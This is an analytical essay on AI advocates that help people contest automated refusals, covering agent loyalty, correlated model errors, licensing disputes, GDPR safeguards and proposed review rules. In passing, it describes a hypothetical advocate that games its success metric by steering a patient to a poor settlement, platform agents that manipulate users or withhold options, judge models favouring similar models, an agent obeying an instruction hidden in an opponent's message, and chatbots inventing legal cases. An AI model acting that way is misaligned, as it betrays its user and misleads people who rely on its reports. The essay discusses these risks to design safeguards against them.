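*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inequalities in the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. Availability includes whether a person can use an agent on offer, given its price, its language and her skills. The paper also distinguishes access to a model from access to a working agent. Almost anyone can ask a chatbot about a refusal, but a useful advocate also needs to request records, keep track of deadlines and send documents to the right place.

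Sharp and colleagues expect general intelligence and the ability to use outside tools and data to be the aspects of quality that matter most for inequality. One may improve without the other. For example, cheap models may soon reason well enough for an ordinary appeal but still lack access to the insurer's records.

The institution has an advantage because it can run more agents than the person appealing. An insurer can assign several agents to one appeal, each looking for a different reason to uphold the refusal. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results most on hard tasks, although the benefit shrank when the agents were very similar. An institution with thousands of agents can also fully contest every appeal, including small ones it would once have paid to avoid the trouble.

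The price of AI tools may matter among claimants too. Corrs Chambers Westgarth describes an Australian academic who won the right to part-time employment with the help of several paid AI tools. He first learned from one of them that he might have a claim, and he used them to anticipate his employer's arguments. In the same month, a dismissed supermarket employee lost after his AI-written submissions repeatedly addressed the wrong legal question, and he had to pay $1,230 in costs. Two cases can't show that better tools explain the different outcomes, since the academic may have had a better claim or used his tools more carefully.

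A free but mediocre advocate could leave a person who already writes her own appeals worse off than if neither side had AI, even though her appeals improve. Suppose it cuts the cost of her effort from $10 to $5, while the insurer's falls from $1 to 10 cents. Her chance of winning then drops from 9% to 2% if merit has no weight, and from 91% to 67% if merit has a weight of 100. These figures are again invented. Someone who would otherwise never have appealed still gains from the advocate.

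In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate large differences in who can afford a good lawyer, and ask whether AI agents call for a stricter standard. They leave open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, and argue that agents could reduce the power of online platforms over their users. The possible remedies they mention include basic services for everyone and certificates that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Certificates might work in a market, where a buyer can walk away from a stronger seller, but a patient whose claim was refused can't choose another opponent, because only the insurer that refused it can pay.

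## Whether people can rely on their own advocate

Even if everyone had an AI advocate as capable as the insurer's or bank's system, they would have to take most of its advice on trust.

### The dependence objection

A borrower cannot tell whether a credit model refused her correctly, and an AI advocate can tell only by doing work that she can't. If the advocate concludes that the lender misused her postcode, or that she has no case, she cannot judge that either, so she has to trust the advocate as she previously trusted the lender.

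An AI advocate may leave a person worse off in one respect. She has reason to doubt a refusal from a company with an obvious interest in the result, but advice from her own advocate sounds like help. If the advocate wrongly tells her to give up, she drops the case, no reviewer opens the file, and nobody finds the mistake. She could ask a second AI system to check the advice, but she would need a reason to trust that system too.

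Taken to its limit, the objection would also rule out relying on doctors and lawyers, whom people hire because they can't do the work themselves. Relying on them can be reasonable if something other than the client's own understanding makes good work likely. Defenders of AI advocates can reply that law and design can align the advocate's interests with the client's, that the client can replace a bad advocate, that she can check its claims one by one, and that lawyers' clients also rely on work they can't do themselves. The comparison with lawyers leaves the other three replies to show that an AI advocate is likely to do good work.

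### What protects a lawyer's client

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyses AI agents using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may want something different. For example, a client who hires a lawyer because she lacks legal skill also lacks the skill to check the lawyer's work.

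The law responds by imposing duties on the agent. Kolt takes them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agent must follow lawful instructions, stay within the authority the principal gave, and tell the principal facts that matter to the task. The agent must also be loyal, which rules out helping the other side in the same matter or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

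These duties are effective largely because people other than the client can detect a breach. Opposing lawyers and judges see a lawyer's work and can recognise a hopeless argument or a missed deadline. The client therefore relies on others who can assess the lawyer and punish bad work.

| What protects a lawyer's client | Position of an AI advocate's client |
|---|---|
| The lawyer owes her loyalty, candour and confidentiality | The software owes her nothing, and the company behind it owes what its contract and the general law require |
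| A bad lawyer can lose money, reputation and the licence to practise | Penalties can reach the company but not the system |
| Judges and opposing lawyers can report misconduct to a professional body | They may notice the same faults but have no equivalent body to tell |
| The lawyer may not act for both sides in a dispute | One AI company may supply both sides |

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work well on AI systems. Bonuses and fines motivate people who want money, but they may not affect software. Designers could give an AI agent a financial stake, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they can't handle an unfamiliar task, which incentives can't fix. Monitoring is also difficult because people would have to supervise a system designed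 to outperform them. A fine might still persuade the company that makes the agent to test it more carefully.

An inspector can test an AI advocate in a way that no lawyer would accept, by giving it 1,000 old files with known errors, changing a name or a date in each, and running it again. Clients could then rely on an advocate they don't understand, as patients rely on medicines that have been through trials. But the results would apply only to the version tested, and companies update their models often. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a rule specifying which updates to government agencies' AI systems require a new procedure. Tests of advocates would need a similar rule.

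### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the fullest case for loyal AI agents. A platform agent deals with the user but serves the company that runs it, while an agent advocate is under the user's control and acts only in her interests.

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether an intermediary represents one party, as a lawyer does, or goes back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests it advances and how far it determines what the parties can do. They describe today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely set the terms. They expect AI agents to develop the same way by default, because the platform companies already have the users and the data, want a return on the billions they have invested, and can buy or obstruct newcomers. An agent that handled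 someone's email, shopping and disputes would also know that person well enough to manipulate them much more effectively than advertising can.

Suppose a customer asks a platform's agent for help with a complaint about a purchase on that platform. Without refusing to help, the agent could suggest a voucher and never mention that the customer can file a formal complaint.

Conflicts of interest can also be less obvious. Fight Health Insurance, the appeal-writing service, earns money from drug companies' patient-access departments. A drug company and a patient both want the insurer to pay for the drug, but their interests may differ if a cheaper treatment would work just as well for the patient. Nothing suggests that the service steers patients, but a patient using it could not easily tell if it did.

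Kapoor and colleagues set three conditions for agent advocates to succeed:

- **Public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own.** They put particular weight on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a supplier of a closed model can change its strategy. They expect small companies, not users themselves, to build most advocates on these models.
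- **Open standards for interoperability and safety.** Agents would need common ways to communicate, and credentials that show who answers for them and whether they owe their user loyalty. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.
- **Market regulation.** Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and people could take their data to another provider.

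Kapoor and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that platform agents may never become reliable enough to matter, or that people may prefer them for their convenience. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the risks would justify moving towards advocates. The second is that advocates are not feasible, because nobody knows how to guarantee an AI agent's loyalty, companies that build advocates will also be tempted by profit, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They accept that loyalty is "far from solved", offer the three conditions as a response, and add that a company can build an advocate without the platforms' consent. The third is that advocates do nothing about criminal misuse, harmful interactions between agents or wider social change. They answer that advocates are meant to address only the harms of platform agents.

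The feasibility objection matters most to someone with a dispute. The three conditions could remove many of a company's reasons to betray its users, but an advocate can also work against its client when nobody intends it to. Kolt points out that capable AI agents tend to achieve the goals their designers can measure at the expense of the goals they can't measure.

Suppose a company trains its advocate to maximise the share of complaints that end in some payment. A patient has a 60% chance of winning $5,000, so her claim is worth $3,000 on average, and the insurer offers $1,000. Accepting the offer counts as a success for the company, while refusing it carries a 40% chance of a failure. The advocate therefore improves its record by telling her to accept, although this costs her $2,000 on average.

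Kolt discusses several remedies. Developers could train agents to remain uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. The law could require agents to disclose conflicts of interest, and could presume that an agent is disloyal unless it explains how its actions serve the user. In the example, the advocate would have to give its estimate of the claim's value and reveal how the company counts successes. The patient couldn't verify the 60%, but a regulator could compare thousands of such estimates with the results.

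### An advocate supplied by the decision-maker

The conflict of interest is clearest when the body that made a decision also helps people challenge it, as with the agency interface that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes. In the article's example, a disability claimant learns from the interface that her medical evidence did not show she was unable to do sedentary work, that an expert found jobs she could still do, and what evidence she would need on appeal. The article describes such high-volume decisions as the most promising use of the interface, because officials apply fairly fixed criteria to each person's facts.

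The interface's great advantage over an outside advocate is access to the case file, the criteria and the findings, which the advocate has to request and may never get. If the agency rejected a claim because a doctor's report was missing, an interface that names the report may help the claimant more than a loyal advocate that has to guess the reason.

But an interface that lists the evidence the claimant lacks assumes the agency's view of the rules is correct. Her own lawyer might argue that the expert used an outdated list of jobs, or that the office applied the wrong test. The interface could omit both arguments and still contain nothing false. As the article observes, officials' letters can discourage appeals in the same way.

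The article's detailed safeguards against slanted explanations are for interfaces that explain proposed regulations to the public, rather than for appeals. Agencies would have to present credible alternatives along with the best arguments for them, outside reviewers would check a sample of the output, and people could sue over a biased explanation. For appeals, reviewers could plant mistakes by officials in test files and count how often the interface pointed them out. The article also recommends that agencies keep audit rights and some expertise of their own, so that they don't become dependent on the vendor.

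Another problem is that the agency may learn whatever claimants tell its interface. A disability claimant might mention that she sometimes does a few hours of paid work, which an adviser at a charity would normally keep private. The interface would therefore be safer as a source of explanations and records, which the claimant could take to an advocate of her choice.

### Invented cases and wrong advice

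A loyal advocate can still get the law wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested AI models on multiple-choice questions, and the best model answered 90.5% correctly. But one appeal can raise several legal questions. An advocate with a 90.5% chance of getting each question right would get five out of five right about 61% of the time, if its errors were independent. The questions in real appeals may be easier or harder than those in the test, and some errors would not affect the outcome.

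Invented court cases are the best-known failure. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. People without lawyers seem to make the same mistake, since South Africa's financial ombud finds invented cases in complaints.

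Anyone with a legal database can easily expose an invented case by looking it up, but poor legal reasoning can sound right to the client throughout the dispute, as it presumably did to the Australian supermarket employee who lost and had to pay costs. AI advocates can also get the client's own facts wrong, as ChatGPT did in Justice Hatcher's test application.

The client usually bears the consequences of these errors. When a lawyer misses a deadline, the client may be able to recover her loss from the lawyer, but someone who sends an AI-written appeal in her own name is responsible for what it says. She will probably notice a wrong date for her operation, but not a wrong legal test. The appeal's overall quality is also hard to judge, as the agent's was for the people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's trading experiment.

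A lawyer who misunderstands a deadline affects only their own clients, while a popular AI advocate could give thousands of people the same wrong date. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, the company can correct it for everyone at once.

### Changing or checking the advocate

Being able to replace the advocate protects a client only if she realises in time that it is bad. A dismissed Australian employee has 21 days to apply to the Fair Work Commission, so a better advocate in the fourth week may be no use to her. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that agents will become harder to leave as they learn more about their users over the years, so they want people to be able to move their data.

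Competition may even lower the quality of advocates if clients can't tell good ones from bad. Kolt refers to the economics of adverse selection, which describes markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. If a careful advocate costs $50 and a careless one $5, and their letters look equally good, most people will choose the $5 one, and the careful company may have to do fewer checks to compete. Published test results would give clients a reason to pay more for the careful advocate.

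The client can check the advocate's claims one by one, which is a better answer to the dependence objection. If the advocate says the lender recorded a €1,200 debt as €12,000, she can open both documents and see for herself, without understanding how the advocate found the error. She can check a quoted policy clause, a payslip or a phone recording the same way. If the advocate links every factual claim to a document, she has to take much less on trust.

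But this only helps her check whether what the advocate wrote is true. Suppose an appeal makes three accurate points about a patient's medical history but doesn't mention that the insurer applied last year's policy. The patient could confirm every sentence and still lose a case she should have won. If the advocate reports that it found no grounds for appeal, she has nothing to check at all. A second adviser could catch such omissions, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same things.

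### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose an Austrian woman applies for a loan and submits a letter from her employer saying that she was in *Karenz* for a year. In Austria the word commonly means parental leave, while in Germany it more often refers to a waiting period. The lender's language model takes the German meaning, records a year without work, and recommends a refusal. Almost any Austrian would notice the error, but her advocate makes it too. Although the advocate uses another company's model, that model's developers trained it on much of the same text. The advocate tells her that the lender's facts are correct and advises her not to object.

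Suppose the lender's system misreads the documents of 100 out of 1,000 applicants, and the advocate also misreads 100. The table compares the outcomes when their mistakes are independent and when 60 of them are the same.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each system | 90% | 90% |
| Files that both misread | 10 | 60 |
| Lender's errors that the advocate can find | 90 | 40 |
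| Chance of an error when the two agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The advocate is equally accurate in both columns, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't show that it finds fewer than half as many of the lender's errors in one as in the other. In the column where it finds fewer, its agreement with the lender is also much weaker evidence that the refusal was right.

Researchers can measure this overlap. One existing measure, called error consistency, is

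k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means the share of files that both systems get right or both get wrong. Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of files, which gives a k of 0. With the shared blind spots they agree on 92%, so k is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model assigns to each answer.

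Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used larger collections of results and also found that more accurate models' errors overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In one collection, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

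These results come mostly from models that are now old, and the first two studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions. They also don't apply equally to all automated decisions. A traditional credit model calculates a score from numbers, so it is unlikely to share a language model's misunderstandings. Shared errors are a greater danger where language models read documents on both sides, as they may with insurance appeals and job applications. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate CVs, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap. But if all the models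 misread a qualified person's CV, no employer would give it a second look, and an advocate with a similar model might make the same mistake.

The problem would be worse if the AI judge resembled the advocate. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and all nine favored models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a parallel test with known answers (51% against 41%). If the same bias affects disputes, an advocate could improve its chances by using the same model as the judge. This would help the client win the arguments the advocate makes, but it would also make the advocate more likely to miss whatever the judge would miss. Goel and colleagues did not test debates, where an opponent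 could point out the error.

Consulting more models doesn't reliably solve this. On the Colombian questions, models that answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. So a client shouldn't rely on a majority vote, but she could check an answer that only one model gives. If only one of 15 models translates *Karenz* as parental leave, she can confirm it at once. On a disputed point of law, she would probably need a human expert.

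### What the client tells the advocate

To prepare a case well, an advocate needs to know things that its client would not tell the lender, such as two missed payments after a separation. Lawyers must keep such information confidential, and legal privilege generally lets clients keep their conversations with lawyers out of court. Privilege developed around human lawyers, so someone who confides in a chatbot cannot assume that privilege protects her.

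Kolt warns that AI agents may use what people tell them for other purposes, such as personalised marketing or training new models. He describes a possible duty of confidentiality that would forbid an agent from disclosing information against its user's interests, and says both regulation and system design would have to support it. Confidentiality is harder to protect when agents pass work to other agents. If an advocate sends a medical file to one service for translation and to another for legal research, the client may not know who has a copy.

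Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what happens to her data. They don't expect effective agents to run on personal devices for some time. Until then, a client may have to choose between a small private model and a more capable one on a company's servers. The small model may be riskier, since a weak agent can reveal its client's secrets to the other side by mistake, like the buyers' agents that revealed their budgets in price negotiations.

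### The client's own account

The GDPR's minimum safeguards include the right to give one's own point of view as well as the right to contest the decision. When an AI system writes the letter, the client may approve it without having expressed her own view. She may have wanted to explain that the refusal humiliated her, or that an employee had promised her the loan by phone. The advocate may have cut both because neither helps the legal argument, though the phone call might have turned out to be important.

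*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* raises a similar concern about an interface that would help people comment on proposed regulations. Its standard questions could force their concerns into categories that miss what they meant, so the article suggests that agencies also accept comments in free form. An AI system can also influence what its user thinks. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a writing assistant with a built-in opinion shifted the views of the people who wrote with it. A client who works on a complaint with an AI advocate may likewise adopt its account of what went wrong.

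People who are ill, or who write poorly in the official language, may be relieved to have someone else put their case, even if the words aren't their own. A rule against AI drafting would hurt them most, especially since better writing seems to improve a complaint's chances.

The advocate could write the legal argument and attach a short, unedited statement from the client about what happened. A clumsy statement might make a worse impression than a polished one, so the client should be free to leave it out. But it could also reveal facts that the advocate misunderstood. If the Austrian applicant wrote that she had spent the year at home with her baby, an officer reading this would know that both systems had misread her employer's letter.

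## Legal standing and procedural rules for AI advocates

A client who signs a letter that her AI advocate wrote is acting for herself, which the law allows. It is less clear whether the advocate may act in her place, or whether a company has to answer the advocate.

### Drafting for a person and representing her

American states reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers, but people may represent themselves. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it for the plaintiff. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that the court saw the rule as protecting clients from incompetent representatives.

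If an AI advocate only drafts documents, the client signs and files them herself, so she can rely on her right to represent herself. An advocate that signs documents or argues at a hearing does what the Illinois court would not let the agent do. The position of an advocate that files on her instructions is uncertain, because it may only be delivering her documents or may have chosen the grounds itself.

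Drafting can also break the rules, because they cover legal advice as well as representation. Kalish points out that the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't extend to an unlicensed friend who advises them. Lucian Pera, a lawyer interviewed for ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, argues that only lawyers may give legal advice but anyone may give legal information. A chatbot that states an appeal deadline gives information, but one that tells a patient to reject a $2,500 offer because her claim is worth $4,000 seems to be giving advice. The patient may need that advice more than she needs to know the deadline.

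Texas and Colorado have both reduced the legal risk of offering software that helps people with legal problems. In the late 1990s, a court held that Parsons Technology had broken Texas law by selling legal forms with instructions. While the company's appeal was pending, the legislature exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer. Colorado's regulator of lawyers has made prosecuting developers of legal help tools a low priority, initially for three years. Lawyers must supervise the developers, who must disclose that they are not lawyers. The regulator designed the policy for people who represent themselves, for instance in a dispute with an insurer.

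A promise not to prosecute does not settle who is responsible for mistakes. According to minutes published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026), a member of a court committee asked who would be accountable for wrong information from an AI tool if the court loosened its rules. Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* describes how South Carolina's highest court provisionally allowed people without a law licence to advise tenants facing eviction, with training, tests and supervision by lawyers. A state could address accountability by imposing similar conditions on an AI advocate and limiting it to one type of dispute.

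### An insurer sues the maker of ChatGPT

A federal court in Chicago is considering whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for practising law without a licence. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, she showed the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's reply was that he was, so she dismissed her lawyers and went to court with its help.

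The court refused to reopen her case in February 2025, but she had already filed another lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon. Nippon attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), and one of them cited an invented case. Capitol Fax's *Illinois court case against ChatGPT highlights problems with AI offering professional services* (2026) puts the total at more than 60 documents and Nippon's costs at about $300,000. Nippon wants $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

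OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, it argues that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it made, and cites OpenAI's report on the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its own agents as acting deliberately to reach a goal.

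Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while denying that the system knows anything. Both positions could be true, since a printed guide to small claims also helps people without knowing anything, although a guide can't read a client's letters from her lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her.

The case was still pending in October 2026, and the ruling may be narrow. Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish thinks a 1917 law that stops corporations from providing legal services would have been a more obvious choice.

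The case also shows how a decision-maker could use licensing law against its customers' advocates. Those rules are meant to protect clients, but here the client's opponent is invoking them. If Nippon gets the order it wants, people with good claims in Illinois could lose ChatGPT's help too. Nippon's complaint about its costs is reasonable, but the court hearing Dela Torre's lawsuits could limit those costs by limiting her filings.

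### DoNotPay and New York's bill

DoNotPay, a subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged that the company had never tested whether its AI system performed as well as a human lawyer. In January 2025 the FTC approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

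DoNotPay settled FTC claims that it couldn't deliver on its promises, without admitting or denying them, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order does not decide whether the company practised law illegally. According to Thomson Reuters' *UPL consumer protection framework*, one commissioner said that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws and that a system giving accurate legal advice might serve the public. An AI advocate that is much worse than a lawyer can therefore comply with the FTC's approach if it is advertised honestly.

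A New York bill would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals, including lawyers. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a company could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, whereas the Texas exemption depends on a warning to the user. The New York bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

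In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves activities such as conducting litigation for authorised people, but anyone may give legal advice. An AI advocate can therefore help someone complain to a company without involving a lawyer.

### What a company must do when someone objects

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They make it easier for companies to automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but Article 22C requires safeguards. A company must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR also requires the last three, but other articles cover the duty to give information.

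*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says a company can't meet these duties by simply repeating its general privacy notice. Someone who was refused a loan might need to know which data the company used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The company should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the decision, and use a system that records the main steps.

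Representations are the person's own account of why the decision was wrong, including any information the company missed. Human intervention means that an employee reviews the decision and can change it. The ICO says the reviewer should be trained, have access to all the relevant data and consider any new evidence. The affected person has to be able to request the review, so random checks of the system don't count.

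The company must act within one month of receiving the request. It can take another two months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but must explain the delay within the first month. An advocate that sends five requests in a week may therefore delay its client's answer.

As under the EU's Article 22, these safeguards do not apply if an employee was meaningfully involved in the original decision, and the reviewer may work for the company. The ICO's guidance is provisional. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice later that year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

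Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025). Under the timetable in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this right has applied since 2 August 2026. Its effect is uncertain because the main rules for those systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

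None of these provisions expressly requires a company to deal with an AI agent. They give rights to the affected person, and the ICO's draft guidance on safeguards does not mention agents. If the person sends a letter that her AI advocate drafted, she is using her own right and the company has to respond. If the agent contacts the company directly, the company may reasonably ask for proof that the agent acts for her. The ICO plans separate guidance on AI agents in 2026/27, which may clarify what companies have to accept.

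### How an agent could prove its authority

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for an AI agent to prove its authority. A company should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that she has authorized what it is trying to do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let someone, for example, give an app access to her online calendar without sharing her password.

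For a patient who disputes a refused insurance claim, it could work like this:

1. The patient proves who she is by logging in to an account that the insurer recognises, or by using a stronger form of digital identity.
2. She describes in ordinary language what the agent may do, such as reading her claim file and sending one objection. Software translates this into permissions that the insurer's computers can enforce.
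3. She issues a credential, a digital document that identifies her and the agent and lists the permissions. It carries a cryptographic signature, which lets the insurer detect a forgery or a later change.
4. The agent presents the credential, and the insurer checks the signature and the permissions. The agent also checks that it has reached the insurer's real system.
5. The insurer allows only the listed actions and keeps a record that both sides can inspect.

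The credential can protect the patient from her own agent's mistakes. If she only tells the agent not to settle, it may misunderstand her or follow an instruction hidden in the insurer's message. If the credential gives the agent no authority to settle, the insurer knows that the agent can't accept an offer. But the credential should not state a minimum settlement, such as £4,000, because the insurer would read it and offer exactly that amount.

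South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends a claim to an insurer's agent. If the agents can't verify each other, an impostor could send fraudulent claims, or the insurer could reject valid ones because it doubts their source. Reliable credentials would give companies less excuse to turn advocates away. But a credential can't show that an agent is loyal or competent, and no law requires companies to accept one. If the credential depends on the insurer's own account system, the insurer could also block an advocate by closing the patient's account.

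### Rules for a review body

Once the advocate has proved its authority, the body reviewing the decision needs rules for the dispute itself. The table lists eight possible rules.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to the file and to testing | The company holds most of the evidence | UK companies must explain significant automated decisions; equal access and testing are only proposed |
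| Checked citations | Advocates invent cases | Courts penalise invented cases; a routine check on filing is only proposed |
| Length limits | Reviewers can't check long submissions | Many courts have them; only proposed for company complaints |
| One independent critique | The reviewer hears only partisan arguments | Only proposed |
| One standard writing style | Better writers may get better results | Only proposed |
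| Panels of judges | One reviewer may be wrong | Some courts and tribunals use them; only proposed for company reviews |
| Publicly funded advocates | Some people can't afford a good advocate | Only proposed for AI advocates |
| A human ruling | Software may repeat the original system's errors | UK and EU law give a right to human intervention in many solely automated decisions |

Equal access to evidence would probably help most, because better arguments can't replace missing evidence. Stewart's legal cases are consistent with this but don't prove it. The advocate would get the same file as the reviewer and could run a limited number of tests on the decision system. Companies would have to remove other customers' data from the file. They may also fear that advocates could pool their test results to copy the model, so a review body might limit each case to ten tests.

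Checking citations takes much less work, particularly if each side has to attach the passage it relies on. Lawyers file faulty citations too, not only people who represent themselves. Realtid reports that a federal judge in San Francisco fined a law firm partner in May 2026 because a junior lawyer had filed invented cases. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also admitted that a filing contained AI-generated errors, including misleading interpretations of the law. Somebody still has to read the attached passage, because the advocate may have misinterpreted a real case.

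Dela Torre's lawsuits show why a page limit may not be enough. If Nippon spent $300,000 responding to about 60 documents, each cost it roughly $5,000, and she could have filed just as many while keeping each one short. A review body could allow each side one submission and permit more in complicated cases. Hackenburg's experiments support limits indirectly, since AI systems lost their persuasive advantage when they had to write at human length and speed.

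For an independent critique, the review body would ask an AI system that works for neither side to check the decision for errors. Unlike the advocate, this critic could report that the decision was right. In Elasky's experiments, one critique helped AI judges as much as a longer exchange, but those judges were assessing programs and puzzles. The body would have to pay for the critic. It would also have to choose a different model from the company's, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

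The evidence for a standard writing style is weaker. In Priest's tests, using a standard style reduced bias in one AI decision system and reversed it in another. Rewriting could also change a fact, so the reviewer would need to keep the original. The evidence for panels is stronger because combining separate votes improved human accuracy in Carro's study, but three reviewers cost about three times as much as one.

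Public funding would help people who can't pay for an advocate, but none of the experiments measured how much a free advocate would improve their results. Taxpayers would also have to pay for testing the advocate and for someone to answer for its mistakes. In disputes with a government agency, a body separate from that agency should run the advocate.

Requiring humans to rule on objections takes staff. If each review takes 30 minutes, 10,000 objections take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time employees. Many governments already accept a right to a human decision in principle. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of it. The forms include appealing to a human, opting out of an AI decision, and excluding machines from certain decisions.

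*The right to human decision* also warns that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear. An official who signs off on an AI recommendation without checking it has technically made a human decision. The ICO's conditions on authority, training and access to the data would help prevent this, as would requiring officials to record which documents they read. There is little evidence that people decide disputes more accurately than AI systems, so the best reason for a human ruling may be that a person has to justify it and answer for it.

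### A refused insurance claim from notice to ruling

Suppose a British health insurer's software refuses to pay £5,000 for a knee operation. The policy excludes knee surgery during a customer's first 12 months. The software has recorded that the patient joined in January 2026, but she joined in June 2022. Suppose also that the insurer has agreed to follow the proposed rules as well as the law.

In a notice sent on 1 June, the insurer explains the waiting period to the patient, gives the date it used and tells her how to object. Article 22C already requires the insurer to inform her about the decision. The date looks right to her because it matches her latest insurance certificate.

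A woman contesting an insurer's automated decision gives a publicly funded AI advocate permission to read her file, run up to ten tests and send one objection. The insurer checks the advocate's credential and gives it access to the file. Under current law, the insurer could refuse to deal with the advocate, and she would have to request her data and upload it herself.

The advocate finds her 2022 application in the file and retests the claim with June 2022 as the starting date. The software approves it. This proves that the date caused the refusal, but not which date the insurer should have used.

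On 10 June, the advocate sends an objection with two points, within the limit of five. One is the wrong date, with the 2022 application attached. The other cites a ruling in a similar case, but the review office removes that point because the citation check finds no such ruling. The patient adds in her own words that she has paid for insurance without a break for four years. The insurer has to act on the objection by 10 July, or by 10 September if it can justify an extension.

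The insurer replies that she moved to a different plan in January 2026, which restarted the waiting period. The independent critic reads both submissions and the file. It confirms that she changed plans but finds a clause that restarts the waiting period only for treatments the old plan didn't cover. The old plan covered knee surgery. The critic gives the page number of each document.

A human reviewer opens both pages, agrees with the critic and orders the insurer to pay. The clause is clear, so she doesn't need a panel. If it were ambiguous, she could ask two colleagues to read the same papers and vote separately. Nobody rewrites the submissions, because the documents are enough to settle the dispute.

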